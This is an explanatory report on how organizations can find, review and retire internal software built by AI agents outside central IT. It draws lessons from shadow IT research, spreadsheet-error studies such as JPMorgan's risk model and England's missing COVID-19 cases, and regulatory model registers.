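# Governing agent-built internal software outside central IT oversight

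## What agent-built internal software is and why it escapes central IT

Agent-built internal software is software that an AI agent writes for use inside an organization. It can be a script, a small application, a link between existing systems or a scheduled workflow. Usually an employee requests it, but sometimes another agent does. Slater-Robins (2026) writes in *The new shadow IT* that staff can now build an entire application in an afternoon, and that what they build tends to be useful, such as a dashboard that saves someone a tedious routine. Central IT, the department formally responsible for an organization's information systems and their security, may not be involved or know that the software exists.

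Organizations have faced similar problems before. Employees built spreadsheets and desktop databases, subscribed to cloud services, assembled applications from ready-made parts and set up software robots that repeat a person's clicks and typing, sometimes with central IT's agreement and sometimes without its knowledge. Organizations now have to work out how to find, review and retire software that an agent wrote, and how far the controls used for those earlier tools apply to it.

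### Shadow IT and business-managed IT

Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that staff use or build for work without central IT's approval or knowledge. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls these "unknown assets", and its 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, includes among them code in unmanaged repositories and cloud accounts that developers opened for testing. People mostly want to finish a task that the approved tools make difficult, and they rarely act out of malice. The software may carry no risk or a critical one, and the organization has no way of telling which.

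In *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues (2018) distinguish who does the work on a system from how openly they do it. They call a system overt when the relevant managers know about it, monitor the work on it and enforce the existing controls, and covert when the managers do none of this. Shadow IT is covert, whoever made it, so software built outside central IT is not necessarily shadow IT. An overt system that a business unit runs in agreement with central IT is business-managed IT.

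These cases show that who builds a system does not determine whether it is shadow IT. At a large German retailer, the e-commerce department built and ran its own web shop, completely separate from central IT. The shop eventually had 250 staff and processed more than 90% of the company's order volume. It was never shadow IT, because the board had commissioned and paid for it and central IT knew about it. At a bank, traders and an outside vendor built a small pricing system, which was not shadow IT either, because they followed agreed procedures and worked with central IT on testing and launch. But an IT employee who quietly builds his own tool creates shadow IT inside the IT department.

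Some systems are neither fully hidden nor fully overt. A marketing group at an electronics company subscribed to an event-management service that an IT project manager knew about, but the compliance department and marketing's own management did not, and nobody monitored it. Kopper and colleagues call that system partially overt. The case does not fit well with the definition in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies that counts a system as business-managed once someone has identified it. A stricter test seems better, because an organization can discover an application without agreeing on who will look after it.

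End-user computing is an older term for applications that people outside IT build for their own work. It covers applications such as a department's spreadsheets, whether or not central IT knows about them. Panko and Port (2013), in *End User Computing*, compare it to dark matter because it is enormous in quantity and importance and largely invisible to corporate IT departments. Kopper and colleagues point out that the term traditionally covers individuals and small, simple solutions. Agent-built software fits the term poorly, because one person with no programming background can now use an agent to build a web application for a whole department.

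### Agents and what they leave behind

An agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three conditions: the software reaches a language model, it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets all three, and so can a home-made script of a few dozen lines. An agent on an employee's laptop acts with that employee's rights, so it can change whatever the employee can.

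Shadow AI is the use of AI tools or agents by staff outside their organization's approval process. The NCSC expects the practice to last because employees adopt new services faster than organizations can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (September 2026). Not all hidden agent-built software comes from shadow AI, since an approved agent can also write an application that central IT doesn't know about. A company that has licensed every AI tool on its laptops may therefore still have many such applications.

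Canale and Soulis call the tool that an employee adopts first-order shadow IT, and the scripts, automations, integrations and MCP servers that an agent then creates second-order shadow IT. MCP servers are programs that offer tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. If some of these creations are themselves agents, they can produce third-order shadow IT without anyone asking them to. Canale and Soulis use this possibility as the basis for a model of how shadow IT might grow.

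How much of this software exists is unsettled. In *Data agents push Vercel to govern citizen developers*, Anthony (2026) quotes Jeanne Grosser, chief operating officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, calling it "probably the biggest explosion we've ever seen in shadow IT". Vercel sells controls for this problem. The interviews on critical infrastructure in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) suggest more limited use. Participants used unapproved AI mainly for text and background research, and seldom for anything that ran by itself or connected to other systems. Some mentioned coding, and a few had built systems that let a model draw on their own documents. These interviews cannot give a rate, and people who work in critical infrastructure may be more cautious than those in a sales department, but the findings are a reason not to assume that home-made applications are already common in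 every office.

### The refund tracker

Take an invented case. An operations analyst at a mail-order company spends every Monday morning exporting refunds from the payments system and working out in a spreadsheet which ones are overdue. One afternoon she describes the chore to a coding agent that the company already pays for. By evening she has a refund tracker. To her it is one thing, a web page, but a good deal more has come into being:

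- Source code, a few hundred lines of it, in a folder on her laptop.
- A hosted page, on a free account that she opened with a web-hosting service.
- A database at the same service, which holds customers' names, order numbers and refund amounts.
- An access key to the payments system. This is a string of characters that lets a program in without a person signing on. She created it from her own account, and nobody has checked whether it can only read refunds or can also issue them.
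- A nightly job that copies the day's refunds and sends each customer's written complaint to a language model, which sorts it under a heading such as "damaged" or "late".
- Colleagues who depend on it. Within a month the customer-service team keeps the page open during calls, and finance copies its monthly total into the accounts.

The colleagues who use the tracker will make it hard to switch off. Real internal tools gather users in the same way. Grosser's team at Vercel openly built a new front end for Salesforce, a system for customer records, and 400 employees use it every day. She also told her interviewers that staff without an engineering background often did not understand authentication and permissions, which are how a program checks who is asking and what that person may do. People were handing access keys to third parties to connect their applications.

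Although an agent built the tracker, the tracker is not itself an agent, because its nightly job only calls a model and stores the label it returns. The model chooses no actions. Canale and Soulis at one point count an automation that calls a model as agentic, which is a looser standard than their own three conditions. If the analyst later let the model decide which refunds to pay and gave it the means to pay them, the job would meet all three conditions, and a mistake would cost money rather than produce a wrong label.

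The tracker is shadow IT because the analyst had not agreed it with central IT and no one oversaw it, not because of anything in the list. Nothing had prompted her to mention it. If she had agreed the arrangement with central IT and someone had overseen it, the same code and key would be business-managed IT.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Most organizations have at least three points where central IT normally learns of new software. The refund tracker goes unnoticed at all of them, even though no one is trying to evade oversight.

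Purchasing works as a check because a new product comes with a contract or an invoice, and someone can hold up the payment until a security review is complete. The analyst bought nothing, because the company already had the coding agent and the hosting account was free. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026) considers departments that use agents to build tools they would once have bought. Its example is Lucid, a software company whose product team evaluated commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie. Nothing suggests that Archie was hidden, but when a department builds a tool instead of buying it, no purchase prompts a review.

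Installation records list the products on each company laptop. A short script has no installer, as Canale and Soulis note, so it leaves no entry. With a good inventory, central IT can see that the analyst has a coding agent on her laptop, but not what she made with it. Her page and database run on somebody else's servers. Some coding agents run entirely in their provider's cloud, so even the agent leaves no trace on the laptop.

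Code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it goes into use, depends on a shared repository. The refund tracker's code is in a private folder, and the analyst, who is not a programmer, has no reviewer and may not know that programmers have them. *The Customer Is the Builder* similarly notes that private utilities and internal workflows may never appear on GitHub, where many developers keep their code.

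The tracker does leave traces. The payments system has a record of the new key, the hosting service has an account in the analyst's name, and the model's provider receives a burst of requests every night. But purchasing staff and code reviewers have no reason to check these places, and laptop inventories don't cover them.

### Three tasks and seven families of control

Governing such software means finding it, reviewing it and retiring it. Finding the tracker means learning that it exists and what it touches. Reviewing it means deciding whether it may continue and on what terms, and naming an owner who is answerable for it. Retirement is the planned removal of the data, the access key and the nightly job as well as the page.

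Nobody can deliberately phase out or take over a system they have not found. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that tools also disappear when people abandon them, but that would be a poor substitute for deliberately phasing out the refund tracker. If everyone stopped opening the page, the key would still work and the customer data would still be in the database. Researchers have paid little attention to decommissioning. Of the 107 studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 3% deal with it, compared with 27% for setting policies and 22% for monitoring and identification.

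The controls on offer fall into seven families.

| Control | What the organization does | What it could mean for the refund tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids staff to build or run software without approval | The analyst breaks a rule, perhaps unknowingly |
| Register | Maintains a list of systems with their owner, purpose, data and status | The tracker has an entry under her name |
| Inspection | Has someone other than the builder examine the software | A reviewer asks whether the key can issue refunds |
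| Central platform with secure defaults | Provides a place to build and host where settings are safe unless someone deliberately changes them | Only colleagues who sign in can open the page |
| Technical detection | Searches laptops, networks and cloud accounts for traces | A scan picks up the nightly calls to the model |
| Approved alternatives | Offers a sanctioned tool for the same need | The payments system gains an overdue-refunds report, and she builds nothing |
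| Expiry dates | Withdraws permission to run unless the owner renews it | The key stops working after 90 days |

These controls have different effects, and an organization can combine them. In the analysis by Canale and Soulis, approved alternatives reduce the number of people who turn to unapproved agents, while tighter access rights slow the rate at which new tools appear. Detection lets the organization retire tools deliberately and measure whether the other controls work, though it has neither of their effects itself. The NCSC leans towards alternatives. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, its advice on shadow AI is to understand why employees use unapproved tools and then provide secure ones.

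A central platform can make software visible without anyone having to report it. The bank studied by Kopper and colleagues offered its departments a platform for connecting their own applications to its core systems, and the platform automatically documented and logged each connection. The bank's chief information officer still expected duplicated and inefficient work to raise costs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on software built by staff does not seem reasonable, given the software's benefits, though a ban may suit critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

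### When a control has worked

Compliance with a policy is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether employees are using unapproved software. Every employee of the mail-order company could sign a rule against such software while the refund tracker kept running. Klotz and colleagues cite one study in which 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so, and another which suggests that greater awareness of the risks may not reduce shadow IT. Punishment can distort the figures further. The NCSC warns that when an organization blames staff, their peers become reluctant to admit to practices of their own. A drop in reported cases after a ban may therefore mean that people have stopped reporting them.

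Better evidence would be fewer incidents, a more complete register or fewer abandoned systems. Incidents matter most, but serious ones are rare in any single company, and an organization that improves its detection will at first record more of them. A fair comparison uses the same counting method throughout.

Checking whether a register is complete requires a second source, because the register cannot show what is missing from it. Suppose the company's register has 80 entries, and a separate search of hosting accounts finds 40 applications, only 10 of them in the register. The register covers a quarter of what the search found, and adding 50 entries for software that everyone already knew about would not improve that. The entries also have to be right. The NCSC's *Asset management* guidance warns against lists that nobody uses and calls for accurate information that supports day-to-day operations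 and decisions.

An abandoned system is one that no one is responsible for but that still runs, holds data or has a working key. The count of abandoned systems can fall because someone shut them down, or because someone entered a manager's name in an empty owner field. The refund tracker would count as owned if the person named in that field knew what its nightly job does and could switch it off.

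## How organizations tried to control spreadsheets and desktop databases

Spreadsheets were the first software that large numbers of office workers built for themselves. VisiCalc went on sale for the Apple II in 1979, IBM's personal computer followed in 1981, and Lotus 1-2-3 spread through offices after 1983. Desktop databases such as dBase let departments keep their own customer or stock records. Before these tools, a manager who wanted a new report usually had to ask the data-processing department and wait. Enthusiasts hoped that staff would clear the backlog of requests themselves and, because they knew the work, build tools that suited it better. Data-processing managers feared wrong figures, conflicting copies of the same data, and programs that nobody could maintain once the builder had left.

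Many of the spreadsheets that staff built themselves became important. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collects several surveys of their use. One organization had 402 non-trivial spreadsheets and rated 46% of them as important or very important. In a survey of 256 people who built spreadsheets, 42% said the most senior user of their figures was the chief executive. Companies nevertheless had few controls over how staff built or tested spreadsheets, and most of these were informal.

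### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent decades collecting evidence on spreadsheet errors, and the error rates he reports depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors looked. Seven field audits up to 2000 found errors in only 24% of spreadsheets. The largest of them, from 1992, counted only mistakes big enough to change a tax bill. Audits from 1997 onwards, which generally used better methods, found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) raised the number of intensively inspected spreadsheets to 85, of which 94% contained errors.

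The 94% figure may not be typical of all spreadsheets, because commercial auditors did most of the inspections, and a company is more likely to pay for several days of checking on a large or worrying model than on a one-page budget. Many errors are also minor. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets under the 2002 US accounting law, reports interviews with two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices, whose separate figures suggested that about 5% of all spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. This estimate rests on only two interviews and may be low, since one set of audits in Panko's table found "major errors" in 91% of 22 spreadsheets. But the share that would need urgent repair is probably closer to 5% than to 94%.

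Laboratory experiments give a firmer rate per cell, because the researcher sets a problem with a known answer and can count every mistake. Across 14 experiments, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. Professional programmers do only a little better, with errors in between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines across four large collections of industrial code inspections. Panko and a colleague found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates and MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience. So having experienced people build every spreadsheet would not have removed the problem.

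Even a low error rate per formula makes at least one error likely in a large spreadsheet. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) calculates that if a proportion *p* of formulas is wrong, a sheet with *n* different formulas has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing at least one error. Suppose 100 different formulas all feed one total, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one error feeds into the total.

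| Share of formulas that are wrong | Chance of an error with 25 formulas | Chance of an error with 100 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, the lowest rate in Panko's field audits | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9%, the average in the experiments | 63% | 98% |

The formula treats errors as independent, which is not entirely true. Someone who misunderstands a tax rule may get ten formulas wrong for the same reason, and such clustering makes an error-free sheet somewhat more likely than the table suggests. Even so, when *Correctness is not enough* applied the formula to a set of real spreadsheets, the calculated probability of at least one error was between 78% and 97% for nearly all of them.

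Builders do not notice most of their errors. In one of Panko's experiments, participants estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the class heard this figure, well over half raised their hands to say they were among the 14% who had not. A control that asks builders to declare their spreadsheets correct therefore adds very little information.

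### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. London traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office could keep adding to its positions partly because of a new risk model that ran on spreadsheets. The model calculated value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about 5 days in 100, and the bank set limits on that estimate.

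The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces the new value-at-risk model to a 2011 instruction to reduce the office's risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The direct way to do that is to sell risky holdings. In December 2011, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, sent his superior a plan to cut the measure by $13 billion, $7 billion of it by changing models. The new value-at-risk model accounted for only $500 million. Martin-Artajo and the model's designer also believed the existing model overstated the risk, so they may have sincerely expected the new one to be more accurate.

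Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, designed the value-at-risk model. He had never built one before. He told the subcommittee that he wrote it in about two months and felt "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure". JPMorgan said that it was somewhat unusual for a business unit's employee to design the unit's risk model, but that bank policy allowed it.

As a control, the bank's Model Review Group examined the model before the office could use it. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the bank's internal investigation, which described staff copying and pasting data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) records that the reviewers called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". They still approved the model, and said that the office should automate it and correct another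 significant flaw.

Meanwhile, the old model was working as intended. On January 16, 2012, it showed that the traders' purchases had taken the office over its $95 million risk limit and the whole bank over its own. The breach lasted four days. Senior managers received notices of it but did not tell the traders to stop. On January 20, the chief market risk officer in London recommended waiting for the new model, which he expected to reduce the portfolio's calculated risk from about $96 million to about $70 million. When the new model took effect, the calculated risk fell by half overnight, according to the subcommittee findings summarized in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

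After the losses were discovered, the Model Review Group reviewed the model again and found that nobody had automated it. The group also found several new errors. One formula divided the difference between a new rate and an old one by their sum, but Hagan had meant to divide it by their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake halved every calculated rate change, and the bank's investigators thought it had probably lowered the reported risk.

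Hagan predicted in his written description of the method that it would give higher risk figures than the old model, but it typically gave figures about 20% lower. He told the subcommittee that he did not know exactly why and had never fully understood the old model. A reviewer who compared his prediction with the output would have had good reason to open the spreadsheet.

The spreadsheet was only one cause of the loss. Traders bought the positions, managers tolerated the breaches, and the London office reported flattering prices that later forced the bank to reduce its first-quarter revenue by $660 million. The bank knew about the model, reviewed it and approved it, so it was not shadow IT. The control failed after the approval because nobody checked whether the office had met the conditions. If the approval had been set to expire on a fixed date unless the office had automated the process,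 somebody would have had to check.

### England's missing COVID-19 cases

A spreadsheet can also fail when all its formulas are correct. In 2020, Public Health England used Excel files in an automated process that transferred positive COVID-19 test results from laboratories to its own systems. The cases were then included in the daily statistics and sent to contact tracers. As testing grew quickly in September, some of the files became too big.

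Accounts differ on what happened next. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) describes case records cut off when a spreadsheet reached its row limit, and the trade publication Digital Health relayed similar reports. Excel's older file format holds 65,536 rows, about a sixteenth as many as the newer one. But the head of the government's test-and-trace service told Parliament that some files had not uploaded because they exceeded a size threshold, and she denied that an old format was the cause. In both accounts, the process dropped the records, and no alarm prompted anyone to act for eight days.

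Staff noticed the gap overnight on Friday, October 2. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports 15,841 missing cases going back to September 25, including 11,968 from the last three days. The agency passed them all to the contact tracers by one o'clock that morning. The patients had received their results on time and been told to stay at home, but the tracers had not contacted the people they might have infected. The following Monday, Health Secretary Hancock told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that tracers had by then reached 51% of the cases, after 6,500 extra hours of work. He also said that the government had decided in July to replace the old system, which was still running in October.

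Researchers disagree widely about how much harm the error did. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas it affected more with areas it affected less, and associated it with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, instead used individual records to compare 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. In the delayed group, tracing finished three days later on average, and there was some extra spread outside households. Among non-household contacts of people whom the delayed patients had infected, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

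The individual records are the better evidence on the people directly affected, but they can't settle the question, because deaths were too rare in both groups to reveal a small difference and patients did not name every contact. Fetzer and Graeber also found that contact tracing as a whole worked less well in the affected areas, which would have harmed people in both groups that Findlater and colleagues compared. The estimate of 1,500 deaths should at least not be cited alone as the error's death toll.

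To catch this failure, the process needed a count at each end, so that somebody would be alerted if laboratories sent 9,000 results and the central system received 7,000. Checking the formulas would not have prevented it. As an immediate fix, the agency split large files into smaller ones, which removed that particular limit.

### Inventories and change controls after Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-known push to control business spreadsheets came earlier, in response to accounting fraud. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Act requires executives of listed companies to vouch for the internal controls behind their financial reports. It does not mention spreadsheets, but many companies assembled their accounts in them, so auditors began to ask how companies controlled those files.

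A typical company first made an inventory of the spreadsheets that fed its accounts and ranked them by importance and complexity. It then introduced change controls for the highest-ranked ones, limiting who could edit each file, keeping numbered versions, logging every change and having a second person approve it. Companies had to rank their spreadsheets because they had so many. Panko cites a count of the Enron spreadsheets that came out in legal proceedings, which found 9,120 files with formulas and more than 20 million formula cells. Another team found 65,806 spreadsheets on department servers in just two organizations.

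An inventory helps an auditor decide where to look, and change control makes it harder to alter a figure unnoticed, but neither tests whether the formulas were right to begin with. If JPMorgan had put its risk model under strict change control on the day it was approved, the model would still have divided by the wrong number. If about 5% of spreadsheets contain a very serious error, a company's inventory of 1,000 files would include about 50 with such errors, with nothing to show which ones they were.

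Evidence that the Act reduced errors is hard to find. Showing a reduction would require comparing error rates before and after companies introduced these controls, and Panko still described detailed inspection of spreadsheets as rare in a 2016 review, fourteen years after the law. The controls may have had other benefits, such as making fraud more difficult or making a named person responsible for answering questions.

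Serious spreadsheet mistakes continue. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) draws on cases gathered by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, a network of researchers and practitioners. The collection's entries for 2026 include Sutter County, which returned $80 million in education funds after an error in an Excel row, and Austin, which overpaid 675 employees after an error in uploading a payroll spreadsheet. Because the collection includes only known failures, it can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Public bodies appear in it often, perhaps because they find it harder to keep their mistakes private.

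### Britain's registers of business-critical models

In October 2012 the UK Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise, the contract to run trains between London and Glasgow, after finding mistakes in how it had assessed the bidders' financial risks. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then led a review of how departments checked the models behind such decisions. The review, published in 2013, recommended that departments keep a list of their business-critical models and put one senior person in charge of each.

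Under the review's criteria, as set out in the National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023), officials should consider how far a model drives essential funding decisions, how far the department's plans depend on it, and whether errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Because the criteria concern consequences, a ten-line spreadsheet can meet them, while an enormous one that nobody relies on does not. A list of the models that meet them is much shorter than an inventory of every file, but someone still has to know that a model exists before judging how much it matters.

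The Ministry of Defence regularly updates its published register of models, and attributes the changes to older models going out of service and new ones arriving. Recording retirements makes a register more useful because readers can tell which models are still in use. The Ministry has also appointed "Modelling Champions" in key parts of the organization and made quality assurance a performance objective for some staff.

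Results across government were uneven. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), published nine years after the Macpherson review, counted 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers. But departments used six different definitions of "business-critical", so the total combines counts made on different bases, and a department with few entries may have used a stricter definition. Nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. The auditors found no public information on 45 of the 75 business-critical models they sampled.

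These figures measure openness and consistency, which may not reflect how well a department checks its models. The auditors also examined how departments produced and used models, and concluded that significant weaknesses remained despite some progress. They did not report whether the models contained fewer errors than in 2012. Companies that now compile AI registers could easily leave the same gap by counting entries without checking what they describe.

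A spreadsheet can also be unsafe when officials know about it. The Stack's *UK housing ministry relies on spreadsheet to value billions of pounds* reports that the British housing ministry uses one to value billions of pounds of loans to home buyers. The National Audit Office examined the calculation and still saw a significant risk that the ministry's accounts would be materially wrong.

### What bank supervisors require

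Banks face more specific demands. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. Under this guidance, banks should keep an inventory of their models and have them tested by people who did not build them. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, addressed spreadsheets and desktop databases directly. It expects large banks that rely on these tools for risk reporting to have an end-user computing policy and apply it consistently.

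The principle of independent review was already in place when JPMorgan approved Hagan's model, less than a year after the American guidance appeared, and the bank nominally followed it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency later called how the bank had put the model into use "shocking" and "absolutely unacceptable". In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay American and British regulators about $920 million over the trading losses. The regulators objected to management and control failures across the whole affair, and it is impossible to say how much of the sum was due to the spreadsheet.

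In December 2021 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million for misreporting how much ready money it had and failing to tell the regulator promptly. One of the figures was wrong because a spreadsheet cell contained a positive number when it should have contained zero or a negative one. Penalties like this give banks a strong reason to write policies and maintain inventories, but they don't show whether banks with good policies make fewer spreadsheet errors.

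### Which controls reduced errors in tests

Inspection is the control with the best experimental support. Panko borrowed the method from IBM, where Michael Fagan developed it for program code in the 1970s. A small team first meets to go through the code line by line, so everyone understands what it should do. Each inspector then searches for errors alone, and the team combines the findings. The inspectors list the errors and leave the programmer to fix them.

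In Panko's 1999 experiment, students inspected a spreadsheet individually and then met in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and the groups found 83%. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) adds that the gain came from the errors that individuals had the most trouble finding. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of people who had worked separately, using every possible group of three, and arrived at 81% without any meetings. The group discussion in Panko's experiment therefore seems to have contributed little, and an organization could have three people check a spreadsheet at different times and merge their lists.

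The earlier sheet, with 100 formulas and a 1% error rate, had a 63% chance of containing an error. If one inspector removes 63% of the errors, 0.37% of formulas remain wrong and the chance falls to 31%. If three inspectors remove 83%, it falls to about 16%. These figures assume that every error is equally easy to find and that no repair introduces a new one, so the true chances would be higher.

Results may also be worse outside the laboratory. The experiment measured how many errors students found in a single exercise, but not how many costly incidents finding them would prevent. In a comparable study of program code, individuals caught 23% of the planted errors and teams of three caught 44%. Results for building spreadsheets in groups are less consistent. In one experiment, 86% of people working alone made an error, compared with 27% of groups of three, but in an earlier one, pairs did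 no better than individuals.

Other popular remedies have weaker support:

- **Checking software.** One study planted errors in a spreadsheet, and the programs that it tested caught 27% of them. Seven testers who used such software on mistakes that people had made naturally found far fewer. All of this predates AI-assisted review.
- **Tidy design.** Many guides advise putting all inputs in a separate section. Panko compared spreadsheets with and without one and saw almost no difference in error rates. He suspects that the separation can make the logic harder to follow.
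- **Looking over the results.** Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little. People who find a few errors this way tend to conclude that they have found them all.
- **Locked cells.** Locking stops users from typing a number over a formula. A survey at an Australian mining company found this mistake in about 30% of its spreadsheets. The lock works, but only against that one error, and in the studies that Panko cites at most half of spreadsheets had it.

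Locked cells come closest to a secure default among these controls, but in Excel the builder has to turn the protection on. If protection were on by default, even builders who had never heard of the problem would have it.

The main objection to inspection is the time it takes. Panko expects proper testing to take 20% to 40% of the effort of developing a spreadsheet, and when researchers suggested that range to spreadsheet developers, they typically said it would be crazy. Code inspectors work best at about 100 lines an hour and tire after an hour or so. If the refund tracker has 300 lines of code, three inspectors would need a combined nine hours, spread over several sessions, to examine what an agent wrote in an afternoon. The mail-order company could not do this for every small tool, but it might do it for the few lines that use the access key, since a mistake there could send customers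 money.

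## Cloud services bought without approval, 2010 to 2022

A cloud service runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet, often for a monthly fee. As these services spread in the 2010s, a department that wanted a system for customer records or file sharing no longer needed its own server or a large budget. A manager could open an account in a browser and pay with a company credit card. Most office spreadsheets had stayed on the company's own drives, but a subscription put data with an outside firm, in an account that central IT might not know about.

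Staff could also bring their own equipment. Waizenegger, Vodanovich and Richter studied manufacturing workers who used private smartphones and apps such as WhatsApp for work without the IT department's formal approval. When such a worker leaves, their work messages remain on a phone the company doesn't own.

Estimates of unapproved cloud use are weak. Klotz and colleagues repeat a figure that 80% of employees use unapproved software, citing an online article in a data-center trade journal. The figure may be right, but it is a share of employees, so it doesn't show how many services an organization would have to find.

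### Why staff went around central IT

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 studies published between 2000 and 2018. The two most often cited causes of unapproved IT, each in 41% of the studies, are shortcomings in the official systems and poor understanding between central IT and the rest of the business. Central IT's slowness is cited in 21%. Some companies demanded extensive documentation even for small pilot projects, and buying software through the official process could take a long time. Cost is cited in 19%, partly because renting a service needs little money at the start.

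The studies mention productivity gains as often as security and privacy risks (33% each). Innovation is the next most common benefit (25%). The other common risks are systems that don't fit together or hold conflicting data (28%) and duplicated effort (26%). Central IT and the departments tend to weigh these differently. In one set of interviews about cloud services, all ten IT managers brought up security threats but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them, so a department may hide a subscription without seeing anything in it to worry about.

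These percentages measure what researchers wrote about, so they don't show that a third of shadow systems made anyone more productive. Of the 107 studies, 63 were qualitative, mostly interviews and case studies, and 22 had no empirical data. Such work can help explain why a department bought something, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens or whether a control reduces it.

The same caution applies to the percentages for governance measures. Policies come up in 27% of the studies and training in 11%, but only 5% discuss closing the gaps in official systems, although 41% name those gaps as a cause.

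### Bans, sanctions and training

Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which four of nine organizations had no policy covering shadow IT. They expect a complete ban to hurt motivation and innovation, and note that prohibitions might have limited effects.

Where a rule does exist, deterrence theory predicts that people will obey it if they expect punishment to be likely and severe. The evidence for this is mixed. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* reports an online survey of people recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Their intention to use shadow IT depended on how useful and easy they expected it to be and on what others around them thought, but not on sanctions. However, respondents reported only their intentions, and they may have had little reason to fear their employer's IT policy when answering.

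*Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* tested whether more severe sanctions changed executives' decisions. The Italian executives behaved as the researchers had predicted, but the Germans did not. Among the Germans, a culture of serving oneself outweighed security awareness and a strong policy. Executives seemed less inclined to use shadow IT when a breach looked more likely. The threat of sanctions may therefore work in one office but not another, and a believable explanation of what could go wrong might deter shadow IT more than a harsher penalty would.

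One reason threats fail is that people find ways to excuse themselves, which criminologists call neutralization. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organizations and found that one excuse, the "metaphor of the ledger", predicted both the intention to use shadow IT and actual use. This excuse is the belief that good conduct makes up for a violation. An employee who has worked late all month, for example, may feel that she has earned the right to ignore one software rule. Reminding her of the rule is unlikely to change much, because she doesn't dispute it. The study is more persuasive than most because it includes behavior as well as stated intentions.

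People who use shadow IT accept different excuses for it than people who don't. Haag and colleagues (2019), in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, found that users were swayed by the belief that others were breaking the rules too, while nonusers excused a colleague if they expected the tool to bring benefits. If a company tries to shock its staff by announcing how many of them use unapproved services, it could reassure those who do.

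Many employees know the risks of shadow IT and use it anyway. *Who is the IT Department Anyway* combines 450 survey responses from a large professional services company with 32 follow-up interviews. It found shadow IT across the company's departments and ranks. Employees knew of significant risks but often did not act on that knowledge, and the same person could be cautious about one thing and relaxed about another. Training makes sense when people don't know the rules, but more of it on data breaches would probably add little at this company.

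Managers' disapproval may also keep shadow systems hidden. *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Wood, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether an employee deserved a bonus. They were less likely to award one if the employee had used shadow IT, even when the results were good. Employees whose unapproved tools work well therefore have a reason not to mention them.

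None of these researchers counted a company's shadow systems before and after a ban. Employers that later banned chatbots could learn from this work why staff might ignore the ban, but not how many would.

### Whether better official systems would help

*Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users?* (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment that casts doubt on whether improving official software would bring shadow IT users back to it. Participants who used a shadow system performed significantly better than those who kept to the mandatory one. They were also more motivated by the task itself and more willing to accept excuses for breaking rules. Yet Klotz and colleagues report that the two groups found the mandatory system equally useful. The experimenters concluded that tailoring the mandatory system "will probably not succeed" if the aim is to prevent shadow use.

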